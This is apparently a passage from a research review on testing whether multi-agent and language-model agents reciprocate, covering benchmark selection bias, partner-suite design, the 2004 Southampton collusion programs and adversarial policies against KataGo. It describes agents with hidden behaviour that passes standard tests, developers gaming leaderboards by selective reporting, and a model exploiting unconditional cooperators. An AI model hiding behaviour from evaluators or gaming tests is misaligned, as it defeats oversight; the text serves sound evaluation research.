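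*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the effect when all N candidates are equally good. On average, the winner's score is too high by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For the suite discussed earlier, with 20 partners and 50 episodes per partner, the standard error of an agent's average cooperation rate was 2.4 percentage points. The last column below uses that figure and assumes that the noise is independent across variants.

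| Equal variants tested | Winner's expected error, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8 |

If 100 variants would all cooperate 80 per cent of the time with the wider population, the one that scores best with the test partners will appear to cooperate about 86 per cent of the time. With 20 new partners, its rate should fall back to around 80 per cent.

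When variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. *Decision System Engineering* defines the reliability of scores as the share of their variation that comes from true quality. If reliability is one half and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about half of the winner's lead over the average should remain in a new test.

Selecting among variants is more misleading when the pass mark allows no failures. Among 100 variants that each fail against 13.9 per cent of partners, about five should pass against all 20 partners in a test, provided their failures are unrelated. A developer who reported one of those five without mentioning the other 95 would appear to have good evidence for a failure rate below 13.9 per cent. A tester who knew about all 100 could correct for the selection by dividing the permitted 5 per cent error by 100, which would raise the upper bound on the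 failure rate to 31.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. The site let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

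Developers usually look at each score, change the agent and try again, as contestants did in the practice phase, rather than choosing from a fixed list of variants. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain that a held-out set then stops giving unbiased estimates, because each new submission can incorporate what earlier scores revealed about the set. Dividing the permitted error by the number of variants also stops working, because that correction assumes the developer chose every variant in advance.

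In practice, the harm is often smaller than this theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites studies that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models lost 3 to 15 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but this seems to have been mainly because the new images differed from the old ones. However, image tests contain thousands of examples, while partner suites often contain fewer than 20 partners, so their results depend much more on which partners happen to be chosen.

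### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to choose an agent with one set of partners and test it with another that nobody has used. For Melting Pot, making these new partners means specifying, training and checking each bot. Once developers have seen the scores and responded to them, the new set no longer counts as unused. A lower score with the new partners is also ambiguous, as it was with the new images, because those partners may be harder. A tester can check this by running tit-for-tat, or another untuned agent, against both sets.

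If new partners are too expensive, the tester can split the existing ones. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly dividing the test examples for language models, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it, and averaging the results. Splitting leaves fewer partners for each purpose. If 20 partners are split once into two groups of ten, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 13.9 to 25.9 per cent.

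Another approach is to tell developers less about how their agents scored. Blum and Hardt's method, called the Ladder, compares each submission with the developer's previous best. If the new one is better by a set margin, the developer sees its score, rounded. Otherwise the developer sees the old best score again. Developers therefore can't build on small gains that came from luck. However, they also get no estimate for most submissions, which makes it harder to improve an agent legitimately.

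The Ladder's guarantee also requires a large test. For k submissions and n independent test cases, with scores between 0 and 1, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log k / n)^⅓. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.08 for 100 submissions and 10,000 cases. For the same 100 submissions and 20 partners, it is about 0.6, which guarantees almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can improve on (log k / n)^½, which is nearly 0.5 for 20 partners.

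Detailed feedback weakens this protection further. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) compares attackers who see only each new best overall score with attackers who see how each leading submission did on every task. The second group produced larger gaps between leaderboard scores and true performance, and more false winners. The contest organisers recommend scoring each substrate separately and adding several welfare measures. This would make it harder to win by excelling at one thing, but publishing all those scores during development would also give teams more to fit. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the detailed scores private until the final ranking.

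Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Testers could then correct for selection. But a developer can still run thousands of variants privately against its own copies of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and a limit on official submissions would not reveal those runs.

None of these measures would have stopped the contest's winner from attacking background players, because that tactic works just as well against new ones. To prevent such attacks, the score has to include how the partners fare. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed measuring background players' points as a secondary metric in 2021, and found that these players usually did better with agents trained to maximise the group's points. Later work has still relied on the focal score. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025), for instance, measures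 generalisation on *Melting Pot* tasks by how well the focal population performs.

Adding partners' points to the score would not show whether an agent reciprocates either. The table gives totals over ten rounds with each of the four partners in Ye and colleagues' suite.

| Agent under test | Agent's points | Partners' points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 104 | 24 | 128 |
| Grim trigger | 96 | 86 | 182 |
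| Tit-for-tat | 90.75 | 98.25 | 189 |
| Always-cooperate | 75 | 150 | 225 |

Always-cooperate comes first on partners' points and on the sum of the agent's and partners' points. Tit-for-tat doesn't come first whatever weight partners' points get in the sum. Always-defect leads if a partner's point is worth less than about 0.13 of the agent's own, grim trigger leads from there to about 0.33, and always-cooperate leads above that. The sum also fails as a score in purely competitive games, where, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, the players' points always add up to zero.

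A welfare measure works better if it takes the partner's conduct into account. Over ten rounds, a tester could require that a partner that always cooperates earn at least 27 points from the agent, and that a partner that always defects earn no more than 15. An agent that always defects fails the first requirement because the cooperating partner earns nothing. One that always cooperates gives the defecting partner 50 points and fails the second. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger meet both requirements, so the tester still needs the partner that defects once and then cooperates to tell them apart.

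These limits are harder to set for a trained partner because it may defect out of hostility or in response to the agent's own defection. If the tester counts every defection against the partner, an agent can provoke the partner by defecting first, then treat its retaliation as a reason to keep defecting.

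## Which kinds of partner do tests miss, and can a better choice of partners cover them?

Fresh partners and private scores make it harder to fit an agent to a suite, but they don't show how the agent treats a kind of partner that the suite never included. Small suites tend to have the same gaps because testers find it convenient to use partners that follow a fixed rule without mistakes, act alone and play short matches. Real partners may do none of these things.

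### Seven kinds of partner that suites often leave out

- A partner that learns during play would expose exploitable leniency. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, ignores isolated defections. A partner that tries a single defection, meets no reply and settles into defecting every other round earns 4 points a round, while the agent earns 1.5.
- A partner that builds trust and then betrays it would expose an agent that relies too heavily on old behaviour. If the partner cooperates for 20 rounds and then always defects, the majority-rule agent keeps cooperating for another 20. The partner earns 100 points in those rounds, compared with 24 from tit-for-tat.
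- A partner that escalates slowly would expose an agent that notices only sudden changes. Suppose the agent counts its partner's defections in each block of ten rounds and retaliates only if the count has risen by three or more since the previous block. A partner that starts at zero and adds two defections per block will defect in every round from round 51 on, and the agent will never retaliate.
- A partner that errs at random would expose an agent that can't recover from accidents. Tit-for-tat itself has this flaw. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points instead of 3. If mistakes keep happening, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose at random.
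- A partner that repairs relations after a long feud would expose a lasting grudge. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe programs that defect for 50 rounds and cooperate from then on. The majority-rule agent would defect through 51 cooperative rounds before it relented, and grim trigger would never relent.
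- Partners that act as a group would expose an agent that judges each partner in isolation. If the agent forgives everyone's first defection, a group of 28 can defect against it 28 times without a reply, though no member has a worse record than a stranger who slipped once.
- A partner that signals its identity would expose an agent that responds to who its partner is instead of what the partner has done.

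The betrayal, the escalation and the feud above each take too many rounds to fit in a ten-round match, so tests need longer matches as well as new partners to cover them.

Testers can take some of these partners from existing studies. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaced the partner's policy with a different one halfway through an episode, and *CooT* also reports results with partners that change suddenly. Rogers and colleagues used a population of 18 standard strategies that includes Adaptive, which keeps a running estimate of how likely its opponent is to defect, and Gradual, which answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on. In that population, tit-for-tat came fourth when every move went as intended and sixth when a tenth of moves went wrong.

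Some studies have used larger collections. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes strategies trained against more than 170 opponents. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises a study of over 195 strategies, in which those that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against more varied opponents. But a large field is not always varied. About half of the 223 entries in a 2004 tournament came from one university.

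### The Southampton entries of 2004

The 2004 tournament marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's published work. Unlike in his tournaments, moves could go wrong at random in one league, and researchers could enter as many programs as they liked. Rogers and colleagues, then at the University of Southampton, entered four teams of 28. In the league without errors, the best Southampton program scored 117,057 points and grim trigger, the highest-placed program from outside the group, scored 100,611, according to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams.

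Each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of seven moves, whatever its opponent did. It compared the opponent's opening with two codes, one for team leaders and one for ordinary members, and acted on the result.

| Opponent | What a leader does next | What an ordinary member does next |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Cooperates in every round | Cooperates in every round |
| Ordinary member | Defects in every round | Cooperates in every round |
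| Stranger | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat | Defects in every round |

In a 200-round match between a leader and an ordinary member, the leader earns 5 points in each of the 193 rounds after the opening, and the member earns nothing. Ordinary members also hold strangers to about 1 point a round, which lowers the scores of the leader's rivals.

Errors made recognition harder. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs both complete a seven-move opening correctly only 23 per cent of the time. The team reduced the problem with a Hamming code, a method from telecommunications. The code uses only 16 of the 128 possible openings, chosen so that any two differ in at least three moves. A program can therefore still identify an opening that contains one wrong move, which raises mutual recognition to 72 per cent.

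The leader would easily have passed a standard test of 200-round matches against always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, with the same pass mark that grim trigger met. It would have played tit-for-tat in 191 of the 200 rounds in each match. Yet it would defect 193 times in a row against a teammate that cooperated every time.

The team even tuned its codes to avoid partners like these. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006) reports that the team tried codes against the 18 standard strategies and kept the ones that led to the fewest mistaken identities.

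A random partner would be more likely to trigger the hidden behaviour. Its opening would match one of the two codes, with at most one move wrong, in one match out of eight, so it would almost certainly be mistaken for a teammate at least once in 30 matches. But each program kept checking its supposed teammates and stopped treating them as teammates if they didn't behave like it. The leader's average cooperation rates would therefore hardly change, and a tester would have to read individual matches to notice anything.

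Rogers and colleagues also measured how much recognition helped. They put one leader and four ordinary members into their population of 18 standard strategies, with a longer code and a tenth of moves going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round and plain tit-for-tat averaged 2.10, although the two treat strangers almost the same way.

It is hard to tell whether other people's programs are working as a team. Slany and Kienreich entered another pair of cooperating programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate typing errors in the email, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. In 2005, Slany and Kienreich themselves suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner of a league for single entries, because both had kept cooperating while the winner defected. They decided the pattern was probably an accident after finding that the same two programs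 had also cooperated with Slany and Kienreich's own entry, without any arrangement.

Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can decide from the code of two programs whether they collude. The proof relies on programs that might run forever without making a move. If a tournament limits the time per move, a tester can run any pair and observe how they play, but still has to work out which pairs to run. A tester who can obtain other agents from the same developer should play them against the agent under test and look for treatment that the partner's moves don't explain.

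### Best-response diversity

Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with partners an agent has never met, have developed a systematic way to choose partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, count two partners as usefully different if they call for different best responses. Their main test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share the points for every soup they deliver. The method has six steps:

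1. List events in the game, such as picking up an onion, and draw random bonuses and penalties for a few of them.
2. Train a partner that receives these bonuses and penalties on top of the game's own points. At the same time, train a second agent that receives only the game's points. The second agent approximates the best response to that partner.
3. Have each pair play, and count how often each event occurs in the best response's play. The counts form a vector.
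4. Multiply the vectors pairwise to get a matrix of similarities, and search for the group of partners whose matrix has the largest determinant.
5. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.
6. Test the agent with every partner. Divide each score by what the best response earns with that partner, and average the middle half of the results.

The determinant measures how widely the vectors spread. It equals 1 if two best responses have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 if both have the vector (1, 0), in which case there is no reason to include both partners. The division in the last step stops a partner from dominating the average just because high scores are easy to get with it.

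To check the method against people, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with humans in two Overcooked kitchens, then ranked them again with different sets of artificial partners. The table shows how closely each ranking agreed with the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Partners used for the ranking | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
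|---|---|---|
| Chosen by best-response diversity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by playing copies of themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, a training method called COLE ranked first when paired with the self-trained partners and fourth when paired with people. These rankings cover only five methods, so the figures would change a lot if two methods traded places, but they show that which agent looks best can depend on the choice of partners.

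The method depends on the list of events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers must understand the task thoroughly to write the list, and that it is unlikely to cover everything partners might do in deployment.

### Minimum coverage sets

Choosing partners by best-response diversity gives a varied group but doesn't show how many partners are enough. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) addresses that question for training. A coverage set is a set of policies containing a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response in the set.

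In one of their games, two players on a grid earn a point if they arrive at the same corner together. Partners can behave in endlessly many ways, but the minimum coverage set has only four policies, one for each corner. A developer could therefore train an agent with four partners, each heading for a different corner.

Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for such partners by training several partners and several responses together. Each response must do better with its own partner than any other response does, and better than it does itself with any other partner. The algorithm adjusts the weight on each requirement during training. In a matrix game with three necessary responses, it found all three, while two earlier methods found only two. In a game about collecting objects in the right order, it found four or five of the six necessary responses.

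Earlier methods sometimes produced self-sabotaging partners, which cooperate with their intended teammate and ruin the game for anyone else. Rahman and colleagues argue against excluding such partners in general, because an agent might meet them. Southampton's ordinary members were partners of this kind. ZSC-Eval, by contrast, includes the game's own points in every partner's reward to prevent sabotage.

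### How results change with the partners chosen

*CooT* and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) both select their evaluation partners by best-response diversity. The second paper chose 12 partners from 24 candidates in one cooking game and 12 from 60 in another. For a mining game from Melting Pot, it instead used the three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two.

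*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses three separate groups of partners. One covers a task's known conventions evenly, another has partners that can follow only some of them, and the last consists of hand-written programs. One program, a "stubborn" tit-for-tat, copies the agent's action only if the action is on a short list. Despite its name, this program tests whether the agent can adapt to a partner of limited ability, not how the agent responds to retaliation.

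An agent's score can vary greatly between partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which four agents on a small grid must each reach a different goal. Agents from five existing training methods scored between 943 and 990 with copies of themselves, but only between 77 and 236 with partners trained by the same method from a different random starting point. The paper's own method, which trains the agent with partners that have to avoid certain positions, scored 982 with copies and 957 with the other partners.

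The partners' style also matters. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested agents with GPT-5-mini, a language model instructed to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The new training method beat one established method in all 18 combinations of personality, kitchen and team size, and beat a second in 13 of them. It averaged 187 points to the second method's 134. A tester who used only combinations from the other five would have missed that lead.

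### Why best responses are a poor guide to reciprocity

In most of these games, all players receive the same score, so an agent loses no points by treating two partners alike if they have the same best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a reciprocating agent must often treat such partners differently. The table lists the best response to each of five common partners over exactly ten rounds.

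| Partner | Best response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Defect in every round | 50 |
| Always-defect | Defect in every round | 10 |
| Random | Defect in every round | 30 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |

The best response to both always-cooperate and always-defect is to defect every time, yet treating these partners differently is the core of reciprocity. If a tester describes each partner by the number of cooperations and defections in the best response to it, both get the vector (0, 10). The determinant for the pair is then zero, so a tester selecting for best-response diversity would drop one of them. The tester would also keep only one of tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

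The tester could separate always-cooperate from always-defect by counting outcomes, such as mutual defection, instead of moves. But the vectors would then differ because the partners' moves differ, and the measure would no longer track what the agent has to do.

The scoring step has the same problem. With the four partners in Ye and colleagues' suite, always-defect earns 100 per cent of the best response's points against three of them and 44 per cent against the fourth, tit-for-tat. Averaging only the middle half of the results drops the tit-for-tat result and gives always-defect a perfect score. Tit-for-tat itself gets 81 per cent, mainly because it doesn't exploit the partners it could.

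Rahman and colleagues suggest extending minimum coverage sets to games in which players' interests conflict, and the definition still applies there. For the five partners above, a minimum coverage set contains two policies, "always defect" and "cooperate until the last round". An agent that learned both, and when to use each, would earn as much as possible. It would also defect against every partner that cooperated unconditionally. Coverage sets can therefore help a developer who wants a high-scoring agent, but they leave out distinctions that a test of reciprocity needs.

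### Choosing partners by the flaws they expose

A better measure would track whether a partner creates situations in which a flawed agent fails to respond as reciprocity requires. The tester first needs a rule for judging the agent's responses. For example, the rule could require the agent to cooperate if its partner cooperated in both of the previous two rounds, and to defect if the partner defected in both. Otherwise, the agent may do either, which leaves room for forgiveness. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats both satisfy this rule.

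The next table shows how often four flawed agents break the rule in ten rounds. The "early lapse" partner defects once and then cooperates nine times. The "betrayal" partner cooperates five times and then defects five times.

| Agent under test | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs early lapse | vs betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Always-defect | 8 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
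| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The early lapse and the betrayal are the only pair of partners that together expose all four agents. With both in the suite, always-cooperate and always-defect are redundant for this list of flaws. Best-response diversity could not have found this pair, because all four partners play a fixed sequence whatever the agent does, which makes defecting in every round the best response to each.

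The determinant from ZSC-Eval still works if the tester uses different vectors, with one entry per flawed agent. In each partner's vector, an entry is 1 if that agent breaks the rule at least once with that partner, and 0 otherwise. The vector for the early lapse is then (0, 1, 1, 0), and the vector for the betrayal is (1, 1, 0, 1). Their determinant is 5, and no other pair has one above 2.

A suite built this way can miss flaws that aren't on its list, and a Southampton leader would not be on most people's lists. The rule also needs an exception for partners that react. If the agent defects first, the partner retaliates twice, and the agent accepts the punishment and cooperates, it is repairing the relationship, and the tester shouldn't count that as a violation.

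### Training a partner to find violations

Testers can also train a partner to find flaws they haven't thought of. They keep the agent fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a new partner, which gets a reward each time the agent breaks the stated rule. If training succeeds, testers can replay the match and check the violation.

The reward has to depend on the agent's violations instead of the partner's points. A partner that learns to earn points from grim trigger will cooperate until near the end, because it would lose too many points by defecting early, and the tester will never see how long grim trigger punishes a defection. A partner rewarded for the agent's unfair defections would soon learn to defect once and then cooperate.

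This kind of search found a weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games without playing Go well. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that formed a ring, a method human experts could learn. KataGo had played millions of games against itself in training without correcting the weakness.

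In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and others tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of it, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Newly trained opponents beat all three.

An unrestricted search may find partners that no agent would meet. GOAT, a training method that Yang and colleagues compare with their own, restricts the search. A generator learns to imitate a range of partners, and an adversary then chooses which of the generator's partners the agent plays with. GAMMA, a similar method, picks them at random. With the 12 held-out partners in one cooking game, GOAT's agents scored 77 to GAMMA's 49 in one kitchen, but the two scored nearly the same in the other three. Restricting the search makes any failure it finds more relevant to ordinary use, but it could also exclude a partner as odd as KataGo's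 opponent. That is a serious loss if somebody might attack the agent.

A failed search shows only that one training procedure found no violation of one rule, and how strong that evidence is depends on the kind of flaw. Reinforcement learning works best when partial progress earns some reward. If an agent defects forever after its partner opens with a secret sequence of 20 moves, a partner trained to find violations earns nothing until it happens to play all 20. Until then it has nothing to learn from and would do no better than a random partner.

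Testers can measure how well their search finds flaws by planting some. They could make 20 altered copies of the agent, each with a flaw such as a grudge, a late betrayal or a short secret opening, and run the same search on each copy. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the real agent has a flaw like these. If the search finds 18 of the 20 planted flaws and then finds nothing in the real agent, that chance should fall to about 2 per cent. If it finds 6 of the 20, the chance should fall only to about 15 per cent. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so both estimates could be too low.

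A developer who repairs a flaw also needs to search again for partners that can exploit the agent. The old partner learned to exploit a weakness that may be gone, so its failure against the repaired agent is little evidence about other weaknesses. Some of the defended Go programs withstood the original attack but lost to opponents trained against the new version.

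## What happens when agents that reciprocate in tests meet new partners?

An agent in use will meet partners it was not tested with, however carefully testers chose the test partners. Researchers say that the agent's behaviour transfers if it carries over to these new partners. It may fail to transfer because the new partner plays differently, the prompt describes the same game in different words, or the game itself has changed. Many studies change two of these at once, so a fall in cooperation often has more than one possible explanation.

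### Reinforcement learners built to reciprocate

In 2018, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to games that unfold over many small moves. Their agent learned a cooperative policy and a selfish one and switched between them according to how the other player behaved. A year later, Tom Eccles and colleagues adjusted a learner's reward according to how sociable the other player seemed. In 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues pursued the same goal with an agent that sees only its own points (*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*).

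The agent learns a function Q, which estimates how many points it will collect after any pair of moves. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move it could make. To estimate what a move is worth to the partner, it applies the same Q with the two seats swapped. Its cooperative policy then maximises

Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂, a),

where s is the state of the game, a and b are the agent's and the partner's moves, b̂ is the partner's predicted response to a, and α is the weight on the partner's interests. Changing the plus to a minus gives a second, hostile policy. The agent starts out cooperating and keeps a running total of how much the partner's moves have cost it, compared with those of a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for K rounds and then goes back to cooperating.

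Morri and colleagues tested the agent with copies of itself and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that settles on mutual defection when trained with other PPO agents. The table gives results for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns the two players a combined 6 points.

| Pairing | Joint points per round |
|---|---|
| PPO with PPO | 2.0 |
| Agent with the cooperative policy only, with PPO | 4.4 |
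| Agent that switches policies, with PPO | 5.99 |

In the second pairing, PPO badly exploited the agent without a hostile policy, taking 3.7 of the 4.4 points. In the third, the two agents cooperated almost all the time, even when the agent with both policies had learned them only from copies of itself and could no longer change them. This is one of the clearest cases of successful transfer to a new partner.

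However, PPO did the adapting, and it kept learning until it found that cooperation earned more reward. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can teach a learner to cooperate. The main experiments include no partner that follows a fixed rule, and the switching rule may handle some such partners badly, because the agent stops evaluating its partner during the K hostile rounds. If one defection passes the threshold and K is five, a partner that defects in round one and cooperates from then on would face defection in rounds two to six. By round four it would have cooperated twice in a row, so the agent's last three defections would break the rule for fair responses used earlier to compare flawed agents.

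*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect reciprocity, in which players help those who have a good reputation. At each step, one player can help another at a loss to itself, and the other then publicly rates the first player. A single learner joins a population whose members all follow one of two fixed norms, Simple Standing or Stern Judging. It must work out how its actions and ratings affect how others treat it later. The paper's method traces that influence through learned models of the other players, and the learner came within 1 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark. Learners trained with four standard methods ended up responding to everyone in the same way.

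This learner was tested in the population it had learned from, so its score is not evidence about new partners. Moving it from one of the two norms to the other should be easy anyway, because under both a player keeps a good reputation by helping those in good standing and can refuse the rest without harming it. A harder test would be a population that uses image scoring, a norm that lowers a player's reputation for every refusal. There, the same agent would damage its reputation by refusing to help a known defector.

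### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used a much more varied set of partners, 43 programs (bots) from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some bots play a fixed sequence, while others look for patterns in the opponent's throws. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and on each throw that isn't a tie, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

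A player can always break even on average by throwing at random, but to win it has to predict its opponent, which usually makes its own throws more predictable. The benchmark therefore reports both a player's average score against all the bots and its largest average loss to any one bot.

| Player | Average score | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (learning agent) | 258 | 11 |
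| Iocaine (bot) | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla (language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Lanctot and colleagues report that several kinds of learner found good counter-strategies in rock-paper-scissors and generalised well, but lost to the strongest bots. Players cannot cooperate in this game, so the result is evidence about adapting to strangers, not about reciprocity. It shows that an agent can do well on average against a varied population and still lose to the strongest players in it.

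One of the experiments also shows how to separate possible causes of failure. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network on games among 30 of the 43 bots to predict their throws, then tested it on games involving the other 13. They examined separately the cases where the predicted bot was new and where its opponent was new.

| | Familiar opponent | New opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bot | 69% correct | 67% correct |
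| New bot | 58% correct | 56% correct |

A new bot lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and a new opponent by only 2. If the researchers had compared only the first cell with the last, they would have seen a 13-point fall without knowing how much each change contributed. Even in the hardest case, accuracy stayed above the 33 per cent expected by chance, so the network had learned something that applied to strangers.

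### Language models with scripted strategies

Affonso made the broadest comparison of language models, with 25 models from seven companies. The table shows how often some of them cooperated after each of their partner's possible moves.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 72.2% | 1.5% |
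| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models clearly responded to their partners' moves. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did, and Llama cooperated slightly more often with partners that had just defected. Affonso's labels are less certain than these rates. For instance, Affonso calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder, although Gemini 3 Pro forgave 2.8 per cent of defections and GPT-4.1 forgave even fewer.

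The rates also pool the rounds from all partners, so they can hide a complete failure to reciprocate with one of them. Suppose 13 partners cooperate equally often, and an agent returns cooperation every time with 12 of them and never with the thirteenth. Its pooled rate would be 92.3 per cent, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. The newest models in the study played only one match per strategy in each game, too few to measure how they treat any particular partner.

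A test result may not carry over to the next version of a model either. Averaged over the cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its agent therefore needs to test it again, even if the agent's partners stay the same.

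### Generous and extortionate partners

Most scripted partners are either simple or plainly hostile. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used four subtler ones, which cooperate with a probability that depends on the previous round. The probabilities are set to link the two players' long-run scores. Two partners are extortionate and keep the larger share of whatever the pair earns above the level of mutual defection. The other two are generous and bear the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation.

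Five small open models played 50 matches of 30 rounds with each partner. The main measure was a model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones, so an agent that ignores its partner scores zero.

Among reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, Qwen3-8B scored +0.53, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model +0.33, and Olmo-3 only +0.02. Two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, averaged −0.03. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

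Only the partners changed here, so the low scores reflect failures to respond to the partner. For Qwen3, though, part of the weakness came from the prompt. Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3's score rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. Without the reminder, it had often calculated the expected points for one round and defected. The reminder made no clear difference to Llama.

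### How a model's view of its partner changes its play

A low cooperation rate can mean that an agent misjudged its partner, or that it judged its partner correctly and took advantage. To tell these apart, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube examined the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They cut off each piece of reasoning after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of five strategies its partner was playing, and what its own next move would be. The probabilities the model gave to the possible answers show how its answers changed as it reasoned.

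The model played 50 matches of 30 rounds with each partner. In one match against always-cooperate, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. In round 14 of another, it became confident that the partner always cooperated, and its probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences. The next table gives averages over all matches.

| Partner | Chance of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Chance of defecting, rounds 21–30 |
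|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 60% | 98% |
| Tit-for-tat | 55% | 73% |
| Grim trigger | 63% | 93% |
| Random | 75% | 93% |

By the end, the model usually defected against all four, but for different reasons. It had identified always-cooperate with near certainty and was exploiting it. With tit-for-tat, it increasingly believed its partner was always-defect. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where its final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

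The set-up made that mistake easier. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and always-defect look the same. The model could have told them apart by cooperating twice, since tit-for-tat would cooperate in the second of those rounds. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, trying this loses 1.7 points on average if the partner always defects and gains 3.7 if it plays tit-for-tat. Even a purely selfish player would therefore do better on average by trying it if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is at least about one in three.

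These results come from one fairly small model, and a stronger one might identify its partners better. That would help it cooperate with tit-for-tat, but it could also help it find partners to exploit.

### Is exploiting an unconditional cooperator a failure of reciprocity?

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube count defection as the optimal move against always-cooperate, which is correct for an agent trying to maximise its own points. Their prompt asked the model which action best served its long-run interest, so it was arguably following instructions. On this view, the test shows competence, and the fault lies in the partner's strategy, which never retaliates.

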